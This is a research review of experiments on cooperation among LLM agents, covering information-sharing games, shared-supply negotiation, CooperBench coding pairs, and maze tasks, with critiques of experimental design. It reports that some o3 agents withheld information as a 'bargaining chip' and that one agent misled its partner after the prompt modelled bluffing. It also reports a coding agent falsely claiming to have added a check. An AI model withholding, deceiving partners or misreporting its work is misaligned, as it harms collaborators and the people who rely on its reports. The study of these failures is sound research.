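Agents could score low because they withheld information or because they failed to ask for it and use it. Yadav and colleagues tried to separate these causes by automating one half of the exchange at a time.

In one condition, which Yadav and colleagues treat as a test of cooperation, the system requested every missing piece on the agents' behalf, and the agents decided whether to send what others had requested. In the other, which they treat as a test of competence, the system truthfully fulfilled every request, and the agents decided what to request and when to submit. The table shows the tasks completed as a percentage of the ceiling.

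| Model | Baseline | Automatic fulfilment | Automatic requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 16.9 | 94.9 | 15.2 |
| **o3-mini** | 50.4 | 92.1 | 17.2 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 38.6 | 95.3 | 18.6 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 45.8 | 75.5 | 70.5 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 64.7 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| **Gemini-2.5-Pro** | 78.9 | 89.2 | 99.1 |
| **Gemini-2.5-Flash** | 30.5 | 25.6 | 86.4 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 5.8 | 14.4 | 30.1 |

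The test works well for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The model did nearly as well as the best models when the system made its requests, but no better than at baseline when the system fulfilled them. Its agents were willing to share but bad at asking, which is a competence failure.

The first three models show the opposite pattern. They came close to the ceiling when the system shared information for them, but did badly when they had to share it themselves, even though every agent that needed a piece was asking for it. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models failed to cooperate and that the shortfall is direct evidence that they withheld or delayed information.

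### Automation also changed the agents' behaviour

The result for o3-mini does not fit this conclusion, because the number of completed tasks fell from about 103 to 35 under automation. If automation had only replaced requests that the agents would have made anyway, and they had shared as before, they should have completed at least as many tasks. Something therefore limited the agents more in the automated condition than at baseline.

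The share of requests that agents answered does not explain the drop either. For GPT-5-mini, this share rose from 45% to 65% under automatic requests, while completed tasks halved. For o3, it hardly changed. For o3-mini, it fell from 94.6% to 76.5%, but an appendix gives a baseline of 70.5% for runs with the same task totals, which would mean the share rose.

Agents also submitted a smaller share of the tasks for which they had all the pieces. GPT-5-mini's rate fell from 95% at baseline to 70% under automatic requests, and o3-mini's fell from 95% to 61%. Unwillingness to help cannot explain this, because submitting such a task raises both the agent's own revenue and the group's. The system would send each agent about seven requests per round at the start of the game, and answering them may have distracted the models from their own tasks. Another possible cause is that the agents had been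 arranging exchanges through their own messages, and the automatic requests disrupted this.

Automatic fulfilment has a similar weakness, because it removes the work of answering requests as well as the opportunity to withhold. At baseline, o3 submitted only 45% of its ready tasks, but it submitted 100% when the system fulfilled requests. So o3 could request and submit when it had nothing else to do, but its score of 94.9% doesn't show that it could also keep up with other agents' requests.

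Counting completed tasks also exaggerates how much information the agents withheld, because a task needs all of its pieces. If each of four requests has an independent 76.5% chance of success, all four succeed only 34% of the time. An agent can ask again in the next round, but if another agent keeps refusing to send a piece, the task can never be completed.

Yadav and colleagues later stated their conclusion more strongly, although their results did not change. In an earlier abstract of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, they wrote that the automations separate cooperation failures from competence failures. In the abstract published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they added that several capable models "actively withhold information", and in the accompanying lay summary they called such models unwilling to help. The automations do not support a claim this strong for o3-mini.

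### A bonus, a protocol and a hidden scoreboard

Yadav and colleagues also tested three changes that left agents in control of both requesting and sharing. One was a bonus of $1,000, or 10% of the revenue from a task, for each piece an agent truthfully sent. This gave otherwise indifferent senders a reason to share. Supplying all four pieces for a task would earn the senders $4,000 between them, or 40% of its revenue.

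The second change gave agents an explicit protocol, with instructions to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as they could. The third hid the scoreboard, so agents could no longer see how much revenue the others had earned.

Yadav and colleagues report effects as changes relative to each model's baseline. On that measure, the bonus helped o3 most, with a gain of 190.7%, while GPT-5-mini gained 99.3% from the protocol and 74.5% from the bonus. The baselines differ so much that relative gains are hard to compare, so the table gives the results as percentages of the ceiling.

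| Model | Baseline | Bonus | Protocol | Hidden scoreboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 16.9 | 49.0 | 30.8 | 20.6 |
| **o3-mini** | 50.4 | 60.3 | 63.1 | 65.2 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 38.6 | 67.3 | 76.9 | 57.4 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 45.8 | 67.3 | 81.6 | 57.8 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 64.7 | 61.7 | 68.5 | 55.0 |
| **Gemini-2.5-Pro** | 78.9 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| **Gemini-2.5-Flash** | 30.5 | 33.4 | 36.8 | 31.6 |
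| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 5.8 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 12.4 |

Measured in percentage points, GPT-5-mini gained more from the protocol (38) than o3 did from the bonus (32). GPT-4.1-mini improved by 113.6% with a hidden scoreboard, but this was a gain of fewer than 7 points, or about 13 extra tasks.

The results for o3 are the best evidence that a model's own payoff affected its willingness to share. A bonus for sharing helped o3 more than twice as much as a protocol that told it to send what others requested. But o3 still reached only 49% of the ceiling with the bonus, compared with 94.9% when the system fulfilled requests. If indifference had been the only problem, the bonus should have brought o3 much closer to 94.9%.

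Part of o3's gain also came from agents submitting more of their ready tasks, which the bonus did not reward. The share of ready tasks (those for which agents had all the pieces) that they submitted rose from 45% to 77%, while the share of requests they answered rose only from 60% to 69%. Dividing completed tasks by the submission rate suggests that the number of ready tasks rose from about 77 to 129. Better sharing and better submission therefore contributed about equally. The o3 agents may have had more attention for their own tasks once they stopped haggling, but the experiment did not test this.

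The interventions do not clearly show that GPT-5-mini withholds help simply because it is unwilling. Yadav and colleagues classify it as having a cooperation failure when they discuss the automations, but describe it as limited by competence when they explain why the protocol helped. The protocol's effect cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the protocol gives instructions about sharing as well as about requesting and submitting. GPT-5-mini answered 62% of requests with the protocol and 60% with the bonus, up from 45% at baseline, so a plain instruction to send information raised its response rate about as much as payment did. Testing the rule about sending separately from the rules about requesting and submitting could show which explanation is right.

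The protocol also shows that a model can know the best policy and still fail to carry it out. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 86.4% of the ceiling when the system made requests on its behalf, but only 36.8% when the prompt told it to make them itself.

Yadav and colleagues hid the scoreboard to discourage agents from competing with each other. This helped o3-mini more than either of the other changes did, but the researchers also removed public system messages and the agents' record of their own earlier thoughts, so models may have done better because the prompt was shorter. In five of the eight models, agents answered a smaller share of requests after the change, though they should have answered more if competition had been making them withhold help. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer tasks, but the confidence intervals overlap.

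### What the agents wrote about their choices

In every round, the prompt required agents to explain their strategy in a field called "private thoughts". Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these explanations for phrases about deliberately withholding information, bargaining or putting an agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's explanations, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip".

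This supports the view that o3 was bargaining, but not that o3-mini was. Yadav and colleagues put the two models in the same group, but o3-mini used such phrases in only 0.1% of its thoughts. At least some of the thoughts also came from runs other than the baseline ones, since the o3-mini runs in this analysis averaged 27 completed tasks, compared with 103 at baseline.

The search was crude because it counted any use of the word "leverage", even as a verb meaning "use". Agents also saw their earlier thoughts in each new prompt, so a phrase that appeared once could easily recur. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model may write an explanation to justify a choice instead of using it to make one.

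The prompt places agents in a company, gives them budgets and sales data, and lists every agent's revenue in dollars. The paper nevertheless describes the trading language as spontaneous, on the grounds that the game has no market or financial framing. A model could have picked up the language of business negotiation from the prompt without intending to undermine the group.

Another o3 thought suggests a different explanation for withholding: "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Agents keep a copy of everything they send. The instructions in the paper's appendix use the word "transfer" and don't mention this, although an agent could have noticed it from its list of holdings after sending something. If some o3 agents misunderstood the rule and thought they would lose what they sent, withholding might have seemed to them consistent with maximising the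 group's revenue. The bonus could then have helped by making up for the imagined loss.

### An instructed goal is not a shared reward

Unlike reinforcement-learning agents with a shared reward, the models in the information game did not learn from the group's revenue. The prompt asked them to maximise the total but also showed each agent its individual earnings next to everyone else's. Nothing in the game made a model put the group's total ahead of its own earnings, or the reverse.

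Instructions to pursue a common goal can also fall short in social dilemmas, where an agent gives something up by cooperating. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a group of 64 Gemini strategies, all given a "Collective" prompt, achieved only 50% welfare efficiency. Groups of Claude or GPT strategies with that prompt did well at every group size, so the effect of the instruction depends heavily on the model.

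Yadav and colleagues did not test a shared reward. Their bonus rewarded agents for sending information, whether or not it helped anyone finish a task. To test a shared reward, an experimenter would replace each agent's individual score with the group's total revenue. Sending a piece that completes a task would then raise the sender's own score, so an agent would have the same reason to share whether it followed the instruction or cared only about its score. If o3 still withheld information, indifference could not be the cause, and the experimenter would have to look for a misunderstanding of the rules, too heavy a workload or a habit of bargaining.

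## Failures that remain after agents can talk

Letting agents exchange messages can greatly increase cooperation and still leave much of the coordination failure unresolved. In several recent studies, pairs of language models that could talk freely usually did worse than a single model doing the same task, even when both agents had the same goal.

### Buying from a shared supply

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had two agents buy resources from a common supply. A typical round offers 10 units of wood at a price of 1, 10 of stone at 1.5 and 6 of gold at 3. Each agent has a budget of 18, can buy at most two kinds of resource, and has three private projects that turn resources into points. Unspent money is worth nothing. If the agents' combined requests for any resource exceed the supply, both get 0 points for the round.

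Each agent can send up to five messages before buying. The agents play four rounds, and the prompt tells each to maximise its own total.

The compatibility ratio measures how far the agents' goals conflict. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the most that each agent could earn with the whole supply to itself, and *M* is the most they can earn together, the ratio is

*M* / (*V*₁ + *V*₂).

In one scenario, the first agent's best project uses five stone and one wood, and the second agent's uses one stone and five wood. Each project earns 9 points. Either agent could complete its project twice and earn 18 points if it had the whole supply to itself. Together they can earn at most 19, so the ratio of their best joint score to the sum of their individual bests is 19/36, or about 0.53. Yao and colleagues used scenarios with ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. At 1.0, both agents can reach their individual best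 in the same round, but they still have to choose compatible purchases.

Even at a low ratio, the purchases with the highest joint total form an equilibrium of a single round. An agent's purchases affect its partner only when the two agents' combined purchases exceed the supply, and then neither gets anything. Any other change that benefited the agent would also raise the joint total, which is already as high as it can be. So, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent never gains by abandoning the best joint plan while its partner keeps to it. The two may still disagree about which plan to adopt, as in the Battle of the Sexes.

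### How much talk helped

The main experiment used GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Yao and colleagues kept only scenarios that every model solved alone when it saw both agents' projects. This suggests the models could do the arithmetic, although each had a single attempt and some may have succeeded by luck.

The table compares pairs of the same model with and without messages. Efficiency is the percentage of the maximum possible points that a pair earned. The other columns give percentages of rounds.

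| Compatibility ratio | Efficiency, no talk | Efficiency, talk | Best joint total, no talk | Best joint total, talk | Supply exceeded, no talk | Supply exceeded, talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 18.0 | 63.2 | 7.5 | 33.0 | 78.2 | 30.5 |
| **0.8** | 29.0 | 75.3 | 18.8 | 54.7 | 67.0 | 18.8 |
| **1.0** | 56.8 | 87.2 | 39.7 | 70.2 | 38.5 | 8.8 |

Talk more than tripled efficiency at a ratio of 0.5, adding about 45 points. It added about 46 points at 0.8 and 30 at 1.0, so it raised efficiency more when goals conflicted than when they were fully compatible. The rate of best joint totals, however, rose slightly more at 1.0 than at 0.5.

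Cheap talk did much to help the agents recover, despite their conflicting goals, because it let them avoid clashes over supply. In this game a clash leaves both agents with nothing, so both want to avoid one, however much they disagree about who should get the stone.

Pairs of different models often did better than pairs of copies of one model. At a ratio of 0.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini reached 79.8% efficiency together, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 63.7% with a copy of itself and GPT-5 mini reached 68.2% with a copy of itself. This may be because two copies tend to make the same demands.

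Even when agents could talk, about 30% of rounds at a ratio of 1.0 fell short of the best joint total. In each of those rounds, at least one agent earned less than it could have, and its partner gained nothing from the loss. The rate varied widely between models. In further tests with fully compatible goals, pairs of Qwen 3.6 Plus reached the best total in 79.2% of rounds, and pairs of MiniMax M2.7 in 35.8%.

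### Revealing the projects

Yao and colleagues tested whether the remaining failures occurred because the agents knew too little about each other's projects. They described both agents' projects in the prompt for pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Across all ratios, efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, and the share of rounds in which the agents exceeded the supply fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. But the rate of best joint totals fell from 52.9% to 50.0%. The researchers conclude that the remaining failures come from how the agents make and keep joint plans, not from missing information.

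How often agents reach the highest combined score is a doubtful measure of coordination when their goals conflict. In the scenario with stone and wood, the highest total is 19, which requires the agents to earn 18 and 1, or 12 and 7. If each completes its favourite project once, they earn 9 each. Neither can then earn more without the other earning less, and an agent with 9 points has no reason to accept 7 to raise the total by 1. Yao and colleagues count this outcome as suboptimal, although it is 95% efficient.

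The results at a ratio of 1.0 are easier to interpret because the best total is also best for each agent. With the extra information, the rate fell from 69.4% to 64.4%. Chance could easily produce a drop of that size with 160 rounds in each condition, but the extra information did not bring the agents close to 100%.

It is also unclear how much the prompt revealed. Yao and colleagues say it removed all differences in information, but they also describe a smaller test of 12 games that "additionally exposed each agent's reward function". The rate of best totals was 64.6% in that test and 50.0% in the main version. If the main version left out how many points the partner's projects were worth, the agents still lacked a number they needed to work out the best total.

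Changing the prompt also had mixed results. In 20 games at a ratio of 0.5, telling pairs of Qwen and Claude to begin by describing their projects raised the share of rounds in which they reached the best total from 20.7% to 28.8%. Telling them to reason about their partner's goals lowered it to 16.3%.

### Settling too early

One reason for the remaining failures is anchoring, in which agents stick to an early plan although a better one exists. Among games that kept the same projects throughout, Yao and colleagues found 339 rounds in which a pair stayed within the supply but missed the best total and had a chance to correct it. The pairs repeated exactly the same purchases after 29.2% of these rounds, compared with 0.6% of rounds in which they exceeded the supply. Exceeding the supply scores 0 points, so agents can see that something has gone wrong, which they can't see from a mediocre score.

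Anchoring was more common with compatible goals (46.0% at a ratio of 1.0) than with conflicting ones (28.3% at 0.5). It was also more common when both agents remembered earlier rounds than when one started each round afresh. For Qwen pairs with compatible goals, the repeat rate was 31 of 51 when both agents had memory and 5 of 24 when only one did. Shared history, which usually helps agents coordinate, could also keep them in a poor equilibrium here.

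Letting the agents see each other's projects made anchoring more common. The rate for Qwen and GPT-5 mini rose from 23.1% to 46.7%, apparently because the agents agreed on a plan sooner and saw no need to reconsider it. Equal splits that wasted points fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%.

Agents could also have taken turns getting the larger share, but they rarely did. The agent with the higher reward changed from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time, and agents alternated through all four rounds in just 2.2% of games.

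### Broken agreements

In other rounds, the agents reached an agreement and then one of them broke it. Yao and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and mark rounds in which an agent's purchases contradicted what it had publicly said it would do. It marked 17.1% of all rounds and 41.7% of rounds in which purchases exceeded the supply. Revealing the projects lowered the rate for Qwen and GPT-5 mini only slightly, from 14.8% to 13.8%.

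In the scenario with stone and wood, for example, the agent that needed wood proposed to take two stone and eight wood, leaving its partner eight stone and two wood. The partner agreed and submitted its purchases. The first agent then bought ten wood instead of eight, which brought the total wood bought to twelve, and both agents earned 0.

This agent could not have profited from breaking its word. The agreement used the whole supply, so any extra wood would cancel the round if the partner kept its promise. Yao and colleagues call the failure "proposer amnesia" and say that the agent's private reasoning contained no reference to the agreement, but the agent assumed in that reasoning that the partner had taken about five to eight stone "as discussed". This looks like a competence failure, because the agent remembered part of the plan but overlooked the crucial part, the partner's two units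 of wood.

Another broken commitment may have been deliberate. An agent wrote privately that its partner had lied in the previous round and could not be trusted. It told the partner that it was leaning toward fiber, then bought nine silicon and no fiber. Both agents earned nothing because together they had asked for too much silicon.

The same label covers both breakdowns in understanding and rational defection, and Yao and colleagues leave separating them to future work. The label is also broad, since a statement such as "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" counts as a commitment if the partner could have planned around it. The prompt also gave agents a reason to treat talk as a tactic, because its sample response included the private thought "I should bluff." A model that misled its partner after reading this may have been copying the example.

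### Coding agents that merge their work

In the resource game, an agent might gain at its partner's expense. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents compatible goals by having them add different features to the same software. The benchmark contains 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Experienced programmers wrote the features and tests, and checked that a single version of the code could contain all the features in a set.

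Two agents each build a feature in their own copy of the code, and each sees only its own assignment. Either agent can message its partner at any time, and the partner sees the message at its next step. When both have finished, the evaluation merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merge succeeds and all tests pass. In 77.3% of tasks, the programmers' own solutions to the two features conflicted, so the agents usually had to account for each other's changes.

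Khatua and colleagues compared pairs of agents with a single agent that implemented both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent using the same model. Averaged over all five models tested, including two smaller Qwen models that did poorly even alone, the loss was 30%. The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

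The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pairs. A lone agent can run the code with both features in place and fix what breaks, while two agents working in separate copies of the code never see the merged result. Human programmers would normally merge, test and repair. The gap therefore includes the effect of working in isolation as well as any weakness in coordination.

Removing the message channel is a cleaner test because it changes nothing else. With messages, four of the five models had significantly fewer merge conflicts, in which both agents' edits collide in the same part of a file. But messages did not significantly change any model's success rate, although agents spent up to 20% of their steps communicating.

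Khatua and colleagues explain this by noting that agents need to agree on who edits which lines to avoid a merge conflict, but they also need to agree on what the code should do if it is to pass the tests. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code should use, so their changes merged cleanly and then failed the tests. An experimenter who measured only merge conflicts would have counted this case as a recovery.

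When an agent's first message contained a plan, merge conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Successful agents also named more files and line numbers, and asked fewer questions per stated plan. These are correlations, so agents that were already doing well may have had more definite plans to share.

In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Success should fall somewhat if each added agent has its own feature to finish. If each agent succeeded independently 83% of the time, all of them would succeed in about 69% of tasks with two agents, 57% with three and 47% with four. The actual decline was steeper, which suggests that larger groups also had more trouble working together.

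### Expectation, commitment and communication

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each to one of three gaps in the agents' abilities.

| Gap | Share of failures | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Expectation** | 42% | An agent hears what its partner is doing but acts as though the partner were not doing it |
| **Commitment** | 32% | An agent does not do what it promised |
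| **Communication** | 26% | Agents do not exchange the information or answers they need |

These percentages correspond to 21, 16 and 13 runs, too few to be confident of the order.

One example of the expectation gap involved an agent that said it would call a function its partner was writing. The partner said exactly where it would put the related code, but the first agent then wrote its own part as if that code would not exist. In an example of the commitment gap, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. The communication gap includes simple cases, such as an agent asking which of two approaches its partner preferred and getting no reply.

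Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the expectation gap. Developers train models to be wary of claims they cannot verify, which is sensible when a user might be trying to mislead them. But a coding agent working in a separate copy of the code has to rely on such claims from its partner. More trust alone would not solve the problem, because a partner's report can be false, as the missing check shows. The researchers suggest that agents paste the relevant code into their messages or agree on exact insertion points, so that promises are easier to check.

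Without being instructed to, successful agents sometimes confirmed who would do what, reserved specific blocks of lines for each agent, or offered each other a choice between fully specified plans. The models were therefore capable of this behaviour, although it was rare.

### Two halves of a maze

A lone agent in CooperBench has all the information, so a pair could do worse simply because combining scattered information is hard. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) controls for this by testing 32 models on 6×6 mazes in three conditions. In the first, one agent saw the whole maze. In the second, one agent saw two maps of the maze, each with a different half of the cells hidden. In the third, two copies of the model each got one of these maps and had to agree on every move. The second and third conditions contain the same information, so a difference between them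 comes mostly from having to work with a partner.

The researchers scored each attempt by how much of the distance to the goal the agents covered. Half the models scored nearly perfectly when given the whole maze, and about a third did significantly worse when given two maps. Almost all did significantly worse in pairs than alone. The drop was especially large for distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model.

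The agents had no reason to deceive each other and could say anything within a limit of 50 turns. They often failed because they did not establish what their words referred to. In one exchange, a Grok 3 agent gave locations as row and column, while its partner read them as column and row. Neither noticed, because the start and the goal lay on the diagonal, where both readings agree. Many smaller models never described their maps and instead asked about one cell at a time.

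The comparison between solo and paired agents is imperfect. A lone agent got a chance to review its answer, but pairs had no equivalent step. All the prompts told agents to hurry because their speed would go on a leaderboard. This probably hurt pairs more, since they needed time to describe their maps. Some recorded failures were also scoring errors. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 agents sometimes explored the maze separately, and the scoring program could not track two positions at once.

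GPT-5, the strongest model tested, was close to an exception. Its apparent failures in the standard mazes came from the scoring program, and its pairs lost very little performance even in mazes ten cells wide. So splitting a task between two agents does not necessarily cause the gap.

Scores depended heavily on which agent spoke first. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. When o3 spoke first, it defined a coordinate system, gave its starting position and asked for the cells it could not see. When it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's looser style.

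This led Davidson and colleagues (Conference on Language Modeling, 2026) to a remedy they call relay inference. They let o3 write the opening message, then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weaker model. That one message substantially improved the results for both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It could not have contained the solution, because o3 had seen only half the maze. Bringing o3 in later to rescue two weak models helped less, and the benefit shrank the longer they had been talking.

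The weaker models could evidently follow a shared way of describing the maze once they had one, so much of their trouble was a failure to coordinate on a convention. An agent can fix this by proposing a clear convention before the others adopt a vague one.

### Messages that leave too much out

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models on the same task, using GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano on mazes with a single solution. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes alone with the whole map, but pairs of the same model that exchanged their full responses solved almost none. The study is not an exact replication, since it used different prompts and a different procedure for choosing moves. It also had no solo condition with two partial maps.

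Shi and colleagues asked what agents should send each other if they cannot share everything they know. They show that one natural choice, sending only the action each agent currently recommends, can fail even for ideally rational agents with the same goal.

Suppose that Alice and Bob have to choose between actions 0 and 1. Alice knows *b*₁ and *b*₃, and Bob knows *b*₂. Each of these numbers is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the probability that action 1 is correct is

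0.5 + 0.20*b*₁ + 0.15*b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10*b*₁*b*₂*b*₃.

If *b*₁ is +1, Alice starts with a probability of 0.70 and recommends action 1. Bob's number moves this to 0.85 or 0.55. He recommends action 1 either way, so Alice learns nothing about *b*₂ from his answer. If he tells her "0.55" instead, she can work out that *b*₂ is −1. If *b*₃ is +1, she then knows the true probability is 0.45 and action 0 is better. Agents that exchange only actions choose wrongly in a quarter of all cases here, while agents that exchange probabilities always make the best choice.

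This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that an action an agent rates at 70% is correct about 70% of the time. Language models often state probabilities that are too high or too low. In the maze experiments, pairs that exchanged stated probabilities usually did no better than pairs that exchanged actions. After Shi and colleagues trained a small program to correct the probabilities, the success rate at least doubled over four rounds of messages.

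Part of this gain had little to do with communication. The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time, and the program could learn to treat any other answer as probably wrong. A simple rule that replaced every "up" or "left" with "down" or "right", picked at random with equal odds, worked about as well as the trained program for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5.

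### When goals agree and the channel works

A conflict of interest is a poor explanation when two copies of a model get lost in a maze, since neither gains from the other's mistakes. A failure that persists after agents can talk is therefore weak evidence that they have different goals. An observer who saw only the outcomes might suspect the coding agents of sabotage, or the maze agents of withholding their maps the way o3 agents withheld information they could have shared without giving anything up.

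Agents can still fail to coordinate when they have a working communication channel. They may lack a convention for using it, as the Grok agents did when they read the same coordinates differently. They may send messages too coarse for them to combine what they know, as Alice and Bob do when they exchange only recommendations. Or they may agree on a good plan and fail to carry it out.

An agent that fails to carry out an agreed plan has a competence failure even if it can do the whole task alone, because working alone doesn't require it to keep promises or remember what another agent is about to do. The agent that bought ten wood knew the prices, the supply and its own projects, and had itself proposed a workable division, so a solo test would not have revealed the problem.

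## Designing the test and reading its result

Most of the experiments described so far changed more than the one feature they were testing. The table compares them.

| Case | What the experimenters changed | What else changed | Did cooperation recover? | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duffy and Feltovich, Chicken** | Private advice | Little | Only with advice worth following | Coordination failure, as far as advice could repair it |
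| **Madmoun and Lahlou, Stag Hunt** | One-word messages | Encouragement to coordinate; stated number of rounds | Almost completely | Coordination failure, repaired by the messages or the encouragement |
| **Madmoun and Lahlou, public goods** | Messages | Probably more punishment | Contributions rose, payoffs fell | Coordination over many rounds; promise-keeping |
| **Lorè and colleagues, four games** | One-sentence messages | Instructions about messages; less alternation | Yes, in all four games | Competence failure in Qwen and Granite; unclear in Gemma and Falcon |
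| **Cobben and colleagues, stories** | An adviser | Moral wording in some prompts | Mostly, even in Prisoner's Dilemmas | Deference to the adviser; concern for more than the payoffs |
| **Ivanov and colleagues, social dilemmas** | A learned mediator | New training with an extra option | Mostly, with constraints | Conflict of interest, overcome by new incentives |
| **Tewolde and colleagues, social dilemmas** | Mediators or contracts | Rules to design, vote on and understand | Mostly, but less in weaker models | Conflict of interest; competence failure in GPT-4o |
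| **Cao and colleagues, negotiation** | Symbols and a shared reward | New training | Mainly with the shared reward | Conflict of interest; failure to learn the channel |
| **Peysakhovich and Lerer, Stag Hunt** | One agent's reward | New training | Often | Coordination failure |
| **Guo and colleagues, Clean Up** | Reward mixing | Easier discovery of delayed benefits | Yes, most at half weight | Conflict of interest; failure to discover cleaning |
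| **Yadav and colleagues, information game** | Automatic requests | More requests to answer | Not in o3; o3-mini got worse | Withholding; overload; disrupted exchanges |
| **Yao and colleagues, shared supply** | Up to five messages each | More turns in which to reason | Partly | Anchoring; broken agreements; disagreement |
| **Khatua and colleagues, coding** | Messages | Nothing, though messages used up steps | No, but merge conflicts fell | Competence failure in working with a partner |

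### When a prompt changes too much

Changing one sentence of a language model's prompt can change more than one cause of its behavior. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) describes how, in experiments where models stand in for people, altering one variable can shift others that the prompt leaves unspecified and the experimenter wanted to hold constant. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), models treat an underspecified prompt as a request for a plausible scenario and fill in the background to fit it. An agent that reads about a message channel might similarly infer that the exercise is about teamwork and cooperate for that reason.

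Both papers warn that the obvious fix, spelling out everything that stays the same, makes models give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. For example, a line stressing that the payoffs have not changed could make an agent think harder about its own payoff.

Varying the two features independently works better. *From Prompts to Constructs* discusses a study that used Chinese for simulated Chinese participants and English for simulated Americans, so nobody could tell whether culture or language caused the differences. Testing both identities in both languages would have separated the two effects. For a message channel, the experimenter needs four prompts, one for each combination of having the channel or not and encouraging coordination or not. Madmoun and Lahlou in effect used only two of the four.

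In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) are less worried. They treat the problem as one of external validity (whether a result carries over to other settings) and suggest addressing it with theory, robustness checks and further experiments. These may be enough to predict how a model will respond to a given prompt, but a diagnosis needs more, because the experimenter learns nothing about the channel if the encouragement restored cooperation.

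### Meaningless messages

Another comparison group can receive messages that carry no information about the game. Without this control, an experimenter may attribute an effect to the messages' content when any extra text would have produced it.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes several versions of this control for agents that exchange numerical vectors instead of words. One version swaps messages between test cases while leaving the receiver's prompt and task unchanged. Others replace the message with zeros, with random numbers statistically similar to real messages, or with the receiver's own message. In one question-answering task, the swapped message always had to come from a case with a different answer.

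The same rule should apply in a Stag Hunt. In Madmoun and Lahlou's cooperative rounds, most messages were the word "stag", so a message taken at random from another cooperative round would usually match the one it replaced. An experimenter who then saw no change in behavior might wrongly conclude that the messages' content did not matter.

Meaningless messages can also change how agents act, however. Lorè and colleagues compared real messages with irrelevant sentences presented as the partner's. Real messages made all four models less likely to switch between actions, by 21.1 percentage points in Qwen, 10.2 in Granite, 6.0 in Gemma and 4.9 in Falcon. Compared with no message, real messages had almost no effect on Granite or Gemma. The two comparisons give different results because the irrelevant sentences made every model more likely to switch. An experimenter therefore needs both a group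 with no channel and a group whose channel carries meaningless messages.

Madmoun and Lahlou used a similar control to find out why practice games had made their agents worse at the public goods game. They kept the practice games but replaced the strategic lessons written by Claude with generic remarks such as "Consider your options carefully". The average payoff rose by 63%, to 251.1 tokens, so the content of the lessons had lowered it. Groups with generic remarks also earned more than groups with no preparation, so practice, or advice of any kind, may have helped.

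### Ceilings and manipulation checks

Testing an agent alone, or comparing its score with the best score perfect play could achieve, helps an experimenter avoid mistaking incompetence for unwillingness to cooperate. However, a solo test misses skills that an agent needs only with a partner.

A scripted partner can help distinguish a competence failure from a conflict of interest. Suppose the partner is a program that keeps every promise and answers every request, and the agent knows this. If the agent abandons the plan and earns less as a result, it probably has a competence failure. If it abandons the plan and earns more, it has a conflict of interest with its partner.

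Experimenters also need a manipulation check, which measures whether a change had its intended effect on the agents, apart from any effect on cooperation. Without one, a failure that persists after the change is hard to interpret, because the agents may never have noticed the change. When Yao and colleagues revealed both agents' projects, they had a language model look for rounds in which the agents misunderstood each other's situation. The share of such rounds fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, yet the agents did not reach the best joint total more often. The agents had evidently taken in the information, so not knowing what the partner was building was not the main problem. The model's labels are only a rough measure, since they agreed only moderately with human annotators' labels.

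In a Stag Hunt, the natural measure is what an agent expects its partner to do. If talk works by reassurance, it should raise the agent's estimate of the chance that its partner will hunt stag above 7/8, the threshold set by Aumann's payoffs. Asking people for a probability may influence their next choice, but with a language model, the experimenter can question one copy of the agent and let another play. Tests of listening, in which the experimenter alters a message and checks whether the receiver's choice changes, can confirm that the agents are using the channel.

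### Varying the channel and the reward

An experimenter who changes the channel and the reward together cannot tell which change mattered. Changing each only on its own can miss an interaction, in which one change works better alongside the other. Four groups cover every combination: no change, the channel change alone, the reward change alone, and both changes together.

Madmoun and Lahlou used such a design to test messages in their public goods game at two multipliers. Messages raised contributions by 23 percentage points at a multiplier of 1.6, and by 45 points, from 55% to 100%, at 4.0, where a contributor loses nothing within a round. Without messages, the higher multiplier raised contributions by only 7 points. Messages therefore helped more when contributors lost nothing by contributing, as one would expect if they mainly fix coordination failures.

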